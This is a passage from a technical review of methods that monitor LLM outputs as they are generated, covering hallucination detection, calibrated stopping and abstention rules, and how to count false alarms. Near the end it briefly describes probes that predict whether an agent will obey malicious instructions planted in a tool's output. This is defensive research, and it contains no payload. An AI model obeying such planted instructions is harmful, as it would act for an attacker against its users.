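Both methods assume that the calibration responses resemble those in deployment. A learned e-process needs calibration responses, although an exact one would not. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, point out that a calibrated rule keeps running after a change of model or dataset even though its guarantee no longer applies. The earlier findings on transfer between tasks make this a serious concern for hidden-state probes.

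The limit also applies only to the average over all correct responses. Suppose 90% of correct answers are about familiar subjects and the monitor interrupts 2% of them, while it interrupts 32% of those about obscure subjects. The overall rate is 5%, but people who ask about obscure subjects lose almost a third of their correct answers.

Labelling errors can make a calibrated threshold too strict or too lax. In the earlier example, the annotator labelled 97 flawed responses as sound, along with the 500 that really were. With a 5% false-alarm target, the threshold could flag only 28 of these 597 responses. Even a score that ranked every flawed response above every sound one would then catch only about 29% of the errors. The threshold becomes too lax if the annotator instead labels sound responses as flawed and these tend to have suspicious scores, because they are then missing from the calibration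 set.

Neither method guarantees that the monitor will catch errors or catch them early, since a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies any limit on false alarms. Recall depends on the score. When Schirmer and colleagues monitored Mistral-7B with a model trained to judge mathematical steps, recall was above 90% at a false-alarm limit of about 30%. With Mistral's own log-probabilities, it was about 50% at the same limit.

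Schirmer and colleagues also show how to limit the share of errors a monitor misses, by calibrating on incorrect responses instead. Their monitors stayed within those limits but raised frequent false alarms when the limit was low. They state that E-valuator can't provide such a limit. Sadhuka and colleagues say it could if one swapped the two hypotheses, but the test would then accumulate evidence that an answer is correct rather than wrong. Schirmer and colleagues also directly tested whether accumulating evidence detects failures better than a single threshold.

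### Rules that stop because an answer is settled

Some systems use e-processes to decide when a model has generated enough. These stopping rules also have formal error limits, but the errors are not false statements.

*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) compares the probability a model gives each token with the probability from a deliberately weakened version, such as one without the retrieved documents. Generation stops when an e-process built from these comparisons reaches its threshold. The guarantee limits the chance of stopping before enough information, as measured by these comparisons, has accumulated. In tests with GPT-4 and two LLaMA-2 models, 13% to 23% of the sequences that met the information standard were still wrong. A rule that also waited for the end of a sentence and a separate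 check of the answer reduced this to 11%.

Estimation errors weaken this guarantee too. On school mathematics problems, the rule stopped too early 12.4% of the time, above the 10% limit. Inflating its variance estimate lowered the rate to 8.3%.

Lee and colleagues' rule needs no calibration data. After each piece of reasoning, they prompt the model for its current answer and count how many times in a row it has given the same one. One e-process grows when this count is above its recent trend, and the model then commits to its answer. Another grows when the count falls, and the model then abstains. Across three models and four sets of mathematics problems, accuracy was 57% with at most half the tokens and 73% with all of them. The formal guarantee limits only the chance of stopping when the count has no real upward or downward drift. Lee and colleagues state that it does not limit the chance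 that an early answer is wrong.

Singh and Chowdhury (2026), in *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment*, sample complete responses until an e-process shows that the model gives one answer more than half the time, then certify that answer. In their experiments, 94.5% of certified answers were correct. But certification shows only that an answer is the model's usual one, and they note that a confidently mistaken model gets its wrong answer certified quickly. If a model wrongly dates the Forth Bridge to 1896 in 97% of its attempts, their formula implies that, with a 5% limit on errors, the test would certify 1896 after about seven samples.

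## Third view: stopping is a decision about the expected outcome

On the third view, a monitor should stop a response only if stopping leads to a better result than letting the model continue. A false statement matters only if it affects that comparison. In a solution to a mathematics problem, the model may make a false statement and correct it two lines later, so stopping at the error would lose a correct answer. Another solution may contain no false statements so far but will still fail because the model has chosen a method that can't work.

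In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a stopping rule based on hidden states. They developed it mainly for tasks with a single final answer that a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

### An extra action with a fixed reward

At each step, Davidov and colleagues let the model either choose a token or abstain, which ends the response. A finished response earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Abstaining earns the same reward r, between 0 and 1, at any step.

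The reward r is the value of what the system does instead of answering, such as passing the question to a person or a stronger model. If the system replies "I don't know", r depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a correct answer scores 1 point, no answer 0 and a wrong answer −c, answering is better than not answering only if the chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), so r is c/(1 + c). A reward of 0.5 means a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, and a reward of 0.9 means it does nine times as much harm.

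The value V of a prefix (the question plus everything written so far) is the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model continues as usual. In an example from Davidov and colleagues' conference slides, a model asked to halve 24 has written "To halve 24 : 24". The next token is "÷" with probability 0.82, which leads to a value of 0.95, or "×" with probability 0.18, which leads to 0.27. The value before that token is the weighted average, 0.82 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.27 = 0.83. The value after "×" is still above zero because the model may correct the mistake.

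The rule stops the response as soon as V falls below r. With r = 0.5, it would stop after "×" and continue after "÷".

### Learning the value from final answers

Davidov and colleagues estimated V by training a small two-layer network on the hidden states of the model's final layer. They had the model write complete solutions, checked the final answers, and labeled every token of a solution 1 if its answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. The training penalty is the cross-entropy described earlier, summed over all tokens.

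This may look crude, because the harmless words "To halve 24" get the label 0 whenever the solution later goes wrong. But the same words also occur in solutions that end well. If 83% of the solutions that start this way are correct, the average penalty for an estimate v is

−0.83 log v − 0.17 log(1 − v),

which is lowest at v = 0.83. The best estimate for any prefix is therefore its value. The proof assumes that the probe can represent the true value at every prefix. In practice a long prefix occurs only once in the training data, and the probe has to generalise from similar hidden states.

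The labels take much less work to produce than those for a hallucination probe, because nobody has to mark false tokens, but they also contain less information. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that final labels do not directly show at which step a solution became unrecoverable. It also trains probes on rollout rates, which are the fraction of correct answers when the model continues a prefix many times. Rollout rates estimate V directly but require generating far more text.

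Like the detectors that judge finished answers, a value probe may learn little more than how hard the question is. According to *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026), most studies that predict success from hidden states do not control for difficulty, which hidden states also encode. Difficulty is a legitimate basis for a stopping decision. If a model solves 30% of problems of a certain kind, 0.30 is a fair estimate of its chance of success before it starts on one. But a probe that reads only difficulty will give nearly the same score throughout a response, so checking it once before the first token would work as well as checking it at every token. In Davidov and colleagues' experiments, checking at every token gave better results than checking once at the start, so their probes probably pick up more than difficulty.

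Comparing V with r also requires accurate probabilities, and Davidov and colleagues found some miscalibration. A developer who only wants to stop a fixed share of responses can ignore the miscalibration, because the ranking of the scores then determines which responses the rule stops.

### What the theorems guarantee

Davidov and colleagues' theorems assume that the monitor knows V exactly. Under the most general one, the rule's average reward is at least as high as that of letting every response finish, because the rule stops only when the reward for stopping, r, is larger than the expected reward for continuing, V. The average is strictly higher if the model can ever reach a prefix with V below r. It is also at least r, so the rule never does worse on average than refusing every question.

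However, the gain over always finishing may be small. If one token can change V by at most L, then V is within L of r when the rule stops a response, unless it stops the response before the first token. Suppose r = 0.5 and L = 0.05, and the rule stops 10% of responses before the first token and another 20% later. The gain is then at most 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.06.

The next theorem compares the rule with a single check at a fixed position, which also stops the response if V is below r. Checking at every token helps when a response goes wrong after the fixed position. Suppose r is 0.5, and V is 0.6 at the check and later moves to 1.0 or 0.2 with equal probability. The single check lets the response finish and earns 0.6 on average. The rule stops the response if V drops to 0.2 and earns r instead, so its average is 0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

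But the rule can also stop a response that would have recovered by the time of the check. The theorem therefore guarantees only that

reward of the rule ≥ reward of the single check − recovery surplus.

Davidov and colleagues use the term "expected recovery surplus" for an average over all responses. If the rule stops a response before the check and its value would have been above r at the check, the response contributes the amount by which it would have exceeded r. Every other response contributes zero. The surplus is zero if the check comes before the first token, so the rule always does at least as well as a decision based on the question alone. It is also zero if a response that falls below r cannot be back above r at the check. The slides' conclusion that the rule beats every fixed position follows only when the surplus is zero.

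Davidov and colleagues also prove that the rule is the best possible one, but under much narrower conditions. The penalty for departing from a reference model, which their general framework includes, must be zero, and the model must already earn the highest possible reward without abstaining. Such a model answers correctly whenever some sequence of tokens would give the correct answer. On any question it can answer, V is 1 throughout, so the rule never stops it. The theorem therefore does not cover models that need a monitor because they sometimes get answerable questions wrong.

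### The value of waiting

For ordinary models, the rule can stop too early. Suppose r is 0.5 and the prefix is worth 0.40. The next step will raise the value to 0.90 with probability 0.4 and otherwise lower it to 0.067, which averages to 0.40. The rule stops at once and earns 0.50. A monitor that waits one step can let the good branch finish and stop the bad one, which earns

0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.66.

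The rule goes wrong because it compares stopping now with never stopping, whereas a monitor that lets the model continue can still stop it later. The difference of 0.16 equals the recovery surplus for a check one step later, 0.4 × (0.90 − 0.50). Davidov and colleagues recognise this "option value of waiting" as an advantage of the fixed check, but their rule leaves it out.

They also state the correct condition for an optimal policy, which is to stop only if r exceeds the expected reward of continuing with the option to abstain later. But their proof that the rule meets this condition sets the reward of continuing to zero because the rule has already abstained. The proof should instead use the expected reward if the rule had continued, which is 0.66 in the example, so an optimal policy would wait.

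In this framework, waiting never lowers the expected reward of a monitor with access to V. Abstaining earns the same reward at the end as at the beginning, and generating more tokens carries no penalty, so the monitor could let the model write its whole answer before deciding. The reward therefore leaves out the main reason to stop sooner, which is to save computation.

A simple case shows how much a badly placed threshold can lower the expected outcome. Suppose every response starts at V = 0.6, V moves in very small steps, and by the end it is clear whether the answer is right. A monitor stops a response when V falls to c. Because V must average 0.6, the share A of responses that the monitor stops satisfies cA + (1 − A) = 0.6. With r = 0.5, the results are as follows.

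| Stop when V falls to | Responses stopped | Correct answers lost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 67% | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 57% | 29% | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 7% | 0.78 |
| Decide at the end | 40% | 0% | 0.80 |

With the threshold at r, the monitor interrupts two-thirds of the correct answers and scores no higher than if it had let every answer finish. The second view's limit on false alarms gives a better result, even by the third view's measure. In the earlier E-valuator example, which also had 60% correct responses, a 5% limit put the threshold at about 0.07, which would score 0.785 here. However, real values can jump, which makes a threshold at r less wasteful, and lower thresholds use more tokens.

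### When each token has a cost

If each token costs κ, the best achievable reward U from a given prefix is

U = max(r, average of U one token later − κ),

and the monitor should stop when r is the larger of the two. In the 0.40 example, waiting is worthwhile as long as the next step costs less than 0.16.

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, worked backwards from the last token to solve the similar problem of when a small model should hand its task to a larger one. In a simulation with 40 tokens per response, the small model was right 60% of the time and the larger model 90%. Handing over carried a computing penalty of 0.15, so it was worth 0.75, and each further token from the small model carried a penalty of 0.002. A rule that compared handing over with finishing began with a threshold of 0.83 on the small model's probability of success, and handed over 62% of questions at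 the first token. The optimal rule waited until that probability fell below a threshold that rose from 0.02 to 0.08 during the response, and used 0.75 only at the very end. It was right 96.0% of the time with an average computing penalty of 0.111, compared with 93.4% and 0.129 for the first rule.

One constant threshold, tuned on the simulation, did almost as well as the optimal rule (95.8% at the same cost). A developer may therefore be able to use a threshold well below r instead of doing the full calculation. But the simulated tokens were independent and carried about 1.7 nats of evidence each, three times as much as the example probe's. Waiting is less useful with a weaker signal because each new token reveals less.

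Waiting also can't correct a misleading signal. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing responses look like successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. Errors that a model makes confidently and consistently could mislead a value probe in the same way.

Shaikh proves that if the evidence is independent from token to token, stopping at a threshold on V is optimal, though the threshold may change at each token. Without that assumption, V may not be enough to decide when to stop. For example, the earlier prefix has V = 0.40 and is about to move to 0.90 or 0.067, while another prefix has V = 0.40 and will stay there until the end. If each extra token carries a small penalty, the monitor should wait on the first and stop the second, but no threshold on V can separate them at that moment because their values are the same.

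In *OS-Pruner*, Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for systems that stop a model's reasoning and request an answer immediately. In their construction, two prefixes have the same small chance of producing a correct answer if reasoning stops now. After one more token, the first prefix would certainly lead to a correct answer, while the second would lead to a wrong one after many more tokens. A rule that applies a threshold to the current chance of correctness must stop both or continue both, so its reward can be smaller than the optimal reward by any factor.

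To distinguish such cases, a probe has to predict more than one number. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (Ni, Abulkhanov and colleagues, 2026) trains one hidden-state probe on Qwen3-1.7B and another on OLMo-3-7B-Think. Each estimates four probabilities: that the current answer is correct, that the final answer will be correct, that some later answer will be correct, and that the current answer will match the final one. If the first probability is low and the third is high, the model may still correct itself. A separate linear rule weighs the predictions against the price of tokens, so a change in price does not require a new probe. Removing either of the last two predictions made stopping decisions worse. The system answers when it stops, as in Ehab and colleagues' work, so these results do not show how well the method would time an abstention.

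In classical stopping theory, the one-stage look-ahead rule compares stopping now with taking exactly one more step and then stopping. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives conditions under which this rule is optimal, chiefly that once stopping now is the better option in this comparison, it remains so whatever happens next. A response that can recover from a low value may violate this condition.

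### How this differs from detecting an onset

In the Forth Bridge response, suppose that after "It opened in 18" the model would write the correct "90" with probability 0.4 and a wrong year otherwise. If one wrong date makes the answer wrong, V is at most 0.40 at this point, even though the response contains no error yet. An alarm here may be justified on the third view, but an evaluation based on the onset would count it as false.

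If the model never corrects the year after writing "96", V is zero at that point and the two views agree. If the model is likely to add "no, 1890", an onset detector should still raise the alarm at "96", but a value-based monitor could let the model continue.

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* divides failed solutions into three groups: those unrecoverable from the start, those that become unrecoverable at some later step, and those still recoverable at every point tested. When a solution becomes unrecoverable partway through, there is also a specific moment to detect under the third view, but it may come well after the first mistake.

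The value also depends on how the model generating the text will continue. Two models could continue the same prefix with different chances of success, so a value probe trained on one may be inaccurate for the other. A hallucination probe, however, can detect false claims in another model's text, because whether a date is false doesn't depend on which model wrote it.

### Answers that are partly true

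The framework works best when a response leads to one answer that is right or wrong. A long factual answer can be partly right. Suppose it contains 30 facts, each with an independent 97% chance of being correct. On average, fewer than one is wrong, but the chance that all 30 are right is only 40%. If the reward is 1 only for a flawless answer and r is 0.5, the rule makes the model refuse before the first word.

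The theorems also allow a reward between 0 and 1, such as the share of facts that are correct. V is then 0.97 at the start and still about 0.94 after one false fact. With r = 0.5, the rule would let the answer continue and leave the false fact in. In either case, the rule cannot remove the one false fact and keep the other 29.

The fixed reward for abstaining causes another problem. Stopping after 25 correct facts earns the same r as refusing at the start, even if the reader has already seen those facts. Davidov and colleagues suggest letting r depend on the prefix, but their reason is that a nearly solved question is worth continuing even at moderate confidence. They do not develop or test the idea.

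*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) describes making uncertain claims vaguer instead of withholding the whole answer. A system could replace "opened in 1896" with "opened in the 1890s", which is true. It would choose how specific to make each claim by comparing expected outcomes. If an exact correct date is worth 1 and a correct decade 0.6, a model that assigns a probability of 40% to the year and 90% to the decade should give the decade, for an expected value of 0.54 instead of 0.40. This method takes extra computation to split the answer into claims and generate vaguer versions, and it may not help when the model assigns a high probability to a false claim.

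## Whether a hallucination has a single start and a lasting signal

The three views differ first on what a hallucination looks like during generation. The first view requires scores that change at a definite token and stay changed long enough for a CUSUM to add up the evidence, while the other two require neither. Whether text meets these conditions seems to depend on the kind of text and the signal measured.

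### The first token in answers based on a source

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured how the signal changes from token to token inside a hallucination. They took the RAGTruth responses of three Llama-2 chat models (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B, and ran each response through its own model again to recover the token probabilities. They then grouped the hallucinated tokens by their position within the hallucinated span, and measured how well simple signals separated the tokens at each position from all non-hallucinated tokens. Entropy separated first tokens with an AUC close to 0.8 on every model. For later tokens, every signal had an AUC only slightly above 0.5. The median span was six to eight tokens long.

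Entropy would behave this way even if the whole span were equally false. Before a model invents a designer for the Forth Bridge, it may spread its probability over many names. Once it has written "Gustave", the next token is almost certainly "Eiffel", so entropy drops even though the name is still wrong.

The result supports the idea of an onset, but it leaves a CUSUM little evidence to accumulate after the first token. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance, the first token's AUC of 0.8 corresponds to 0.71 nats of evidence, and a later token's AUC of 0.55 to only 0.016. About 45 later tokens would therefore supply as much evidence as the first. A seven-token hallucination would supply about 0.8 nats, while a run length of 100 tokens between false alarms requires a threshold of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

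The figure of 0.8 may also overstate how clearly a false claim stands out, because the comparison group includes easily predicted tokens, such as "the" and the second halves of names. The first token of a true name is also hard to predict. Snel and Oh compared hallucinated and non-hallucinated tokens by position, but they counted non-hallucinated tokens from the start of the response, not the start of a claim. Within single responses, the AUC of the first token varied widely.

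Other signals last longer. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, the logistic regression that judged each word separately had an AUC of 0.73 over all hallucinated words. The average hallucinated span is about ten words long, so about a tenth of these words are first words. Even if the regression had ranked every first word perfectly, the remaining words would need an average AUC of 0.70 for the overall AUC to reach 0.73.

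But the sentence-level scores and running averages among its features persist because of how they are computed, so a high score at the sixth word may only repeat the evidence from the first word. Snel and Oh suggest that hidden states might show the effect of position more strongly than entropy does, but they did not test this.

### More than one start

Snel and Oh report that between 45% and 59% of the responses with a hallucination, depending on the model, contained a second, separate one. If hallucinations began at a constant rate in responses of equal length, the share would be 18% to 31%. These counts cast doubt on Itkin's argument that onsets are rare enough to treat each response as having a single change.

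Hallucinations therefore cluster in some responses. Those responses may be longer or their questions harder, or one error may make the next more likely. In either case, a raised risk of error may persist, rather than a single error. A score that stayed high between two false claims would give a CUSUM more evidence to accumulate, but an evaluation based on token labels would count those high scores as false positives.

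### What span labels build in

The persistence of about 0.9 in RAGTruth follows from the way people annotate, so it is not evidence of a lasting state inside the model. Annotators highlight phrases, and every token in a phrase gets the same label. In a phrase of n tokens, a hallucinated token follows another n − 1 times, and the phrase ends once. The estimated persistence is therefore 1 minus the reciprocal of the average phrase length. For example, if an annotator marks "opened in 1896", which is four tokens long, the persistence is 0.75, although only "96" is wrong.

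The same caution applies to another figure from *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion*, which reports that one word's label removes 76% of the uncertainty about the next word's label. If someone labeled the words in a text that belong to book titles, each label would also largely predict the next, but this would not show that the model had entered a lasting state.

Span labels can also distort the results in the other direction. If an annotator marks "1896 and still", the span includes two harmless words that no detector should flag, and these pull the AUC of later tokens towards 0.5. An annotator who starts too early, at "opened", lowers the AUC of the first token instead. Snel and Oh still found an AUC of 0.8 for the first token, which suggests that annotators often start close to the token where the model was least certain. They acknowledge that annotation is subjective and could skew their results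 either way.

For grounded summaries, there is fair evidence of an onset in the model's uncertainty. The evidence for a lasting state is much weaker because it comes mainly from the labels and from features that repeat.

### Short factual answers

In a short factual answer, a single token often decides whether the answer is right. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, had Qwen2.5-1.5B complete each of 61 prompts 20 times. On 27 prompts, the model produced at least two correct and two hallucinated completions. For one of these, "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", it gave the correct answer, Naypyidaw, three times and wrong answers such as Yangon 17 times.

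In 23 of the 25 prompts that Akarlar analysed, the next-token probabilities of the correct and wrong runs separated immediately after the first generated token. Part of this apparently sharp onset is automatic, because runs that have written different words will have different probabilities for what comes next. Akarlar notes that the method measures the consequences of the split, not its cause.

To test whether an error persists, Akarlar copied a hidden state from a wrong run into a correct one, at one layer and one token, and let the model continue. At the most effective layer, this turned 87.5% of the outputs into hallucinations. Copying in the other direction corrected at most 33.3% of the wrong runs, compared with 10.4% correct answers from rerunning the prompts. Correction also seemed to need repetition. At layer 20, the share of runs corrected rose from 12.5% when Akarlar replaced the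 hidden state at one token to 33.3% with four tokens in a row. Itkin cites this work as causal support for the idea that a hallucination persists.

Akarlar reports controls only for the correcting direction, which weakens the evidence for the asymmetry. If only 10.4% of untouched runs end correctly, almost 90% do not, so a corruption rate of 87.5% may be close to the failure rate without any intervention. A better comparison would let correct runs continue past the same token undisturbed, or with a hidden state from another correct run.

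The results are also noisy, since each condition had only 24 trials. Replacing the hidden state at the same layer and token corrupted 87.5% of runs in one experiment and 58.3% in another. In the other direction, the same kind of replacement corrected 20.8%, 29.2% and 12.5% of runs in three experiments, a spread nearly as large as the apparent benefit of repetition.

Even a solid result would show only that the model sticks to its error, not that a probe can keep detecting it. In Akarlar's example, the model answers "Yangon" and then adds, correctly, that it is the largest city in Myanmar. The answer is still wrong, but the added text contains no further falsehood.

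Some short answers may have no onset that a probe can detect. Akarlar trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, and its predictions correlated at 0.78 with how often the model hallucinated on that prompt. The probe mostly distinguished between kinds of prompt, since the correlation disappeared among prompts about invented things and among those with a false premise. Still, the model hallucinated in all 20 of its answers to nine of the 22 prompts about invented things, such as a fictitious treaty. If the probe's score on such a prompt is already high before the first token, a detector that waits for a change may never detect one.

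### Long reasoning

A lasting state seems most plausible in long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can affect dozens of later sentences. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* treats each sentence as a step and gives it two labels. The step-level label records whether the sentence itself introduces something false or unsupported, and the prefix-level label records whether the reasoning as a whole has gone wrong by that point. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled about 200,000 steps from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The answers averaged 18 to 32 steps.

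The step-level probe reads a weighted average of the hidden states in the sentence, with weights that grow exponentially so that the last token counts about 2.7 times as much as the first. The researchers chose this weighting because a later token's hidden state can contain information from all the earlier tokens in the sentence. The probe's AUCs were 87.8%, 86.7% and 93.3% on the three models, compared with 82.3%, 81.0% and 90.4% for a plain average over all tokens so far.

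On Llama, the probe scored 85.5% using the last token alone, so much of the signal remains at the end of the sentence. In RAGTruth, by contrast, the entropy signal faded after one token. This is the best evidence so far that hidden states hold information about an error for longer than output probabilities do. However, the tasks and labels differ, and the probe cannot identify which token was wrong.

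The signal changes during an answer. On Llama, the AUC fell from about 0.89 in the first third of the steps to about 0.82 in the last third, while recall at a fixed threshold rose from about a third to more than 80%. The researchers attribute the rise in recall partly to stronger evidence in later steps and partly to errors being more common there.

The falling AUC suggests that the evidence does not get stronger. In the last third, precision (the share of flagged steps that were false) was about 75% and accuracy 74%. Together with the recall, these figures imply that the probe flagged about a third of the sound late steps, compared with a few percent of the early ones. The scores therefore rise for both sound and false steps, and a CUSUM with a fixed threshold would count that shared rise as evidence of an error.

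The labels also show that at least 29% to 50% of the steps in a hallucinated state, depending on the model, introduced no new mistakes. On Llama, 59% of steps had the prefix-level label, but only 39% had the step-level one. The figures were 51% and 36% on Qwen, and 28% and 14% on the DeepSeek model. During the steps without new mistakes, there are no fresh errors to detect, so only a signal that persists after the earlier error can keep accumulating.

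The prefix-level probe is meant to give such a signal. It takes the same weighted average and the step-level score as input, and its AUC over all steps was 87% to 88%. Its score rises quickly after an error and falls only after several sound steps. In one example, Llama was asked when the author of "I think, therefore I am" lived. It digressed into false claims about Descartes's birthplace, and the score rose from 0.22 to 0.88 within seven steps. The model then returned to the question and gave the right dates, but eight sound steps later the score was still 0.71, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would have stopped a correct answer.

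Part of the persistence comes from the labelling rules. Claude had information on whether the final answer was right, and the prefix-level label had to end as "hallucinated" if the answer was wrong and as "sound" if it was right. The researchers discarded answers that broke this rule, as well as answers in which the label returned to "sound" on a false step after five or more steps in the hallucinated state. About 73% of the Llama answers were wrong and therefore had to end in the hallucinated state, whatever their last steps contained.

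A puzzle about five golfers shows what can go wrong with such labels. At step 12, the model claimed that two compatible statements contradicted each other, and the prefix-level score jumped from 0.24 to 0.52. The labeled onset, however, is step 24, where the model began to contradict itself openly. The score then rose to about 0.85 and stayed high to the end. The model answered that Mya finished second-to-last, which counted as wrong because the answer key lists Dan. But the puzzle as printed states that it was Mya, so the final label is based on a mistaken key, even though the model's reasoning was certainly confused.

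### A brief excursion instead of a lasting state

By contrast, Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, found a signal in hidden states that weakens after the first error. They averaged the hidden states in each step and projected them onto a few directions chosen to separate the first wrong step from correct ones. In this projection, 83.9% of first wrong steps lay more than one standard deviation from the correct steps, but only 41.1% of later ones did. The labels count every step after the first error as wrong, even though the deviation fades.

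They also prove that a simple threshold can find the first error without a lasting signal, as long as the first wrong step deviates clearly more than the correct steps before it. Their bound on the chance of failure grows with the number of earlier steps, because each one could trigger a false alarm.

The contrast between 83.9% and 41.1% comes partly from the method's design. The directions weight later wrong steps only a quarter as much as first wrong steps, and the method centres each response on its own correct steps. This centring requires the labels, so Alvarez and Baheri describe this version as a diagnostic tool. They trained a second version that needs no labels, but it reads the whole response before judging any step, so it cannot run during generation.

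The second version also transfers badly. It had an AUC of about 94% on the model whose hidden states it was trained on and between 33% and 59% on others. On ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions with the first wrong step marked, it located the first error 34% of the time, compared with 46% for plain entropy and 69% for the version with labels.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Hidden states could contain one component that responds to a new error and another that indicates that the reasoning has already gone wrong. Each study trained its probe on labels that favored one of these patterns and then found that pattern, so neither shows which pattern would dominate in a probe trained on labels that favored neither.

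Results from output probabilities are also mixed. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) used the average and peak uncertainty in the first 128 to 2,048 tokens to predict whether a final answer would be wrong. They tested 23 combinations of model and task, with models ranging from Qwen3.5-2B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some early part of the reasoning predicted failure better than the full text in 14 combinations, while the full text was generally best in the other nine. Llama-3.1-8B fell into the first group on school mathematics and the second on competition mathematics, so the pattern depends on the task as well as the model.

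The early advantage was small, averaging 0.013 on a 0-to-1 scale of how well the predictions picked out failures. Thoria and colleagues also chose the best of several cut-offs in each case, which favours early ones, and averaging over a longer text dilutes an early peak even if the later tokens are harmless. Their results still make it doubtful that evidence of failure always keeps accumulating. For long reasoning, a lasting signal is plausible in some tasks, but nobody has yet separated it from the effects of the labels, answer length and question difficulty.

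### What data would settle the question

The most useful data would be hidden-state scores for every token, aligned at the first false token and compared with scores for true claims of the same kind. For the Forth Bridge, this would mean comparing the false "1896" with the true "1890" and following both through the rest of the sentence. Several annotators would mark only the tokens that have to change, as in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, and would separately mark true text that depends on the error. The length of a highlighted phrase would then no longer determine how long the signal appears to last.

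Researchers would need to estimate how much evidence each new score adds to the earlier ones, because an AUC for each position would count repeated evidence again. A CUSUM has evidence to accumulate if the tokens after the first false one add several nats before the false claim ends, but not if they add only a few tenths of a nat.

Annotators should label long reasoning without knowing the final answer, and no rule should determine the last label. Sampling many continuations from each step would separately show when the model's chance of success fell. Together, the two records could show whether a probe responds to the false step, the reduced chance of success, or the length of the answer.

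A first step would be to average the scores at each token position, which would take little work because the probes of Obeso and colleagues already score every token of thousands of true and false names, dates and citations. The probes would have to be trained on all tokens equally, without the part of the training loss that rewards a single high score, because that part may itself concentrate the signal in one token.

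## How false alarms and delay should be counted

The three views also use different units. The first uses false alarms per token and the second uses the number of interrupted responses, so a monitor that looks good by one measure can be useless by the other. Studies also measure delay differently, starting from different points and averaging over different cases.

### From tokens to responses

Itkin compares monitors mainly at a run length of 100, or one false alarm per 100 faithful tokens. RAGTruth's test portion has about 341,000 tokens in 2,700 responses, or 126 tokens each. If the alarms fall independently, the share of sound responses of this length with at least one is

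1 − 0.99¹²⁶ = 72%.

The table shows the run lengths needed for stricter limits. The last two columns show the logarithm of the run length divided by 3.5 nats per token, Itkin's estimate of the evidence in the features, and by 0.78, the rate Itkin's trained network achieved.

| Run length (tokens) | Sound responses interrupted | Floor on the delay | Predicted delay of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
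| 100 | 72% | 1.3 tokens | 5.9 tokens |
| 2,460 | 5% | 2.2 tokens | 10 tokens |
| 12,500 | 1% | 2.7 tokens | 12 tokens |

The floor barely changes, but the network's predicted delay grows to about 11 tokens, the average length of a hallucination in RAGTruth, so many hallucinations would end before the alarm came. These predictions may be optimistic, since the measured delay at a run length of 100 was about twice the predicted delay.

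Itkin is aware of the difference and chooses the run length because Lorden's bound is stated in the same unit. That is reasonable for comparing a monitor with the theory, but someone deciding whether to let a monitor stop responses needs the second column.

The second column assumes independent alarms, but the network's false alarms probably cluster because its scores on faithful text stay correlated over about 22 tokens. If each interrupted response contained three false alarms on average, a run length of 100 would mean interrupting 42% of sound responses instead of 72%.

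*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives bounds that hold however false alarms cluster. With n chances of a false alarm, each with probability p, the probability of at least one lies between p and np (or 1, if np is larger). For 126 tokens at 1% each, that range runs from 1% to 100%, so the per-token rate barely constrains the per-response rate. At one false alarm per 2,460 tokens, the upper bound is 5.1%. Independence is therefore close to the worst case when the false-alarm limit is strict, and a developer who assumes it will rarely underestimate the per-response rate by much because of clustering.

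Response length matters more. A monitor that falsely interrupts 5% of 126-token responses would interrupt 33% of 1,000-token ones at the same false-alarm rate per token. A per-response false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also gives the lengths of the sound responses.

The right unit for counting false alarms depends on what the system does with an alarm. If it stops the response, only the first alarm counts. If it highlights words, a reader has to check every highlight, so false alarms per 1,000 tokens is a fairer measure. If it makes several attempts at a task, the unit may have to be the whole task. Gao calculates that a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent attempts.

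Gao also tested this kind of counting on probes that predict whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent will obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's output. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. One probe had an AUC of 0.92 over single attempts, but when its threshold was set for false alarms in 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors, set for 10%, raised false alarms in 19% and 20% of cases. Any score, including one for hallucinations, could likewise rank attempts well but make a poor alarm.

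### How many alarms are right

A user who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be correct, which depends on how common hallucinations are. In RAGTruth's test set, 35% of responses contain one. Itkin's network, with its scores summed in a CUSUM, caught 24% of these at a run length of 100. In 1,000 responses, that makes 84 correct alarms and about 470 false alarms on responses without hallucinations, if alarms are independent. Only 15% of the alarms would be correct, and the share would be lower if it also counted false alarms raised before the error in responses that contain one.

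If recall stayed at 24%, limiting interruptions to 5% of sound responses would raise the share of alarms that are correct to 72%, and a 1% limit would raise it to 93%. But Itkin does not report recall at these limits. If recall fell to 10%, about half the alarms would be wrong at the 5% limit.

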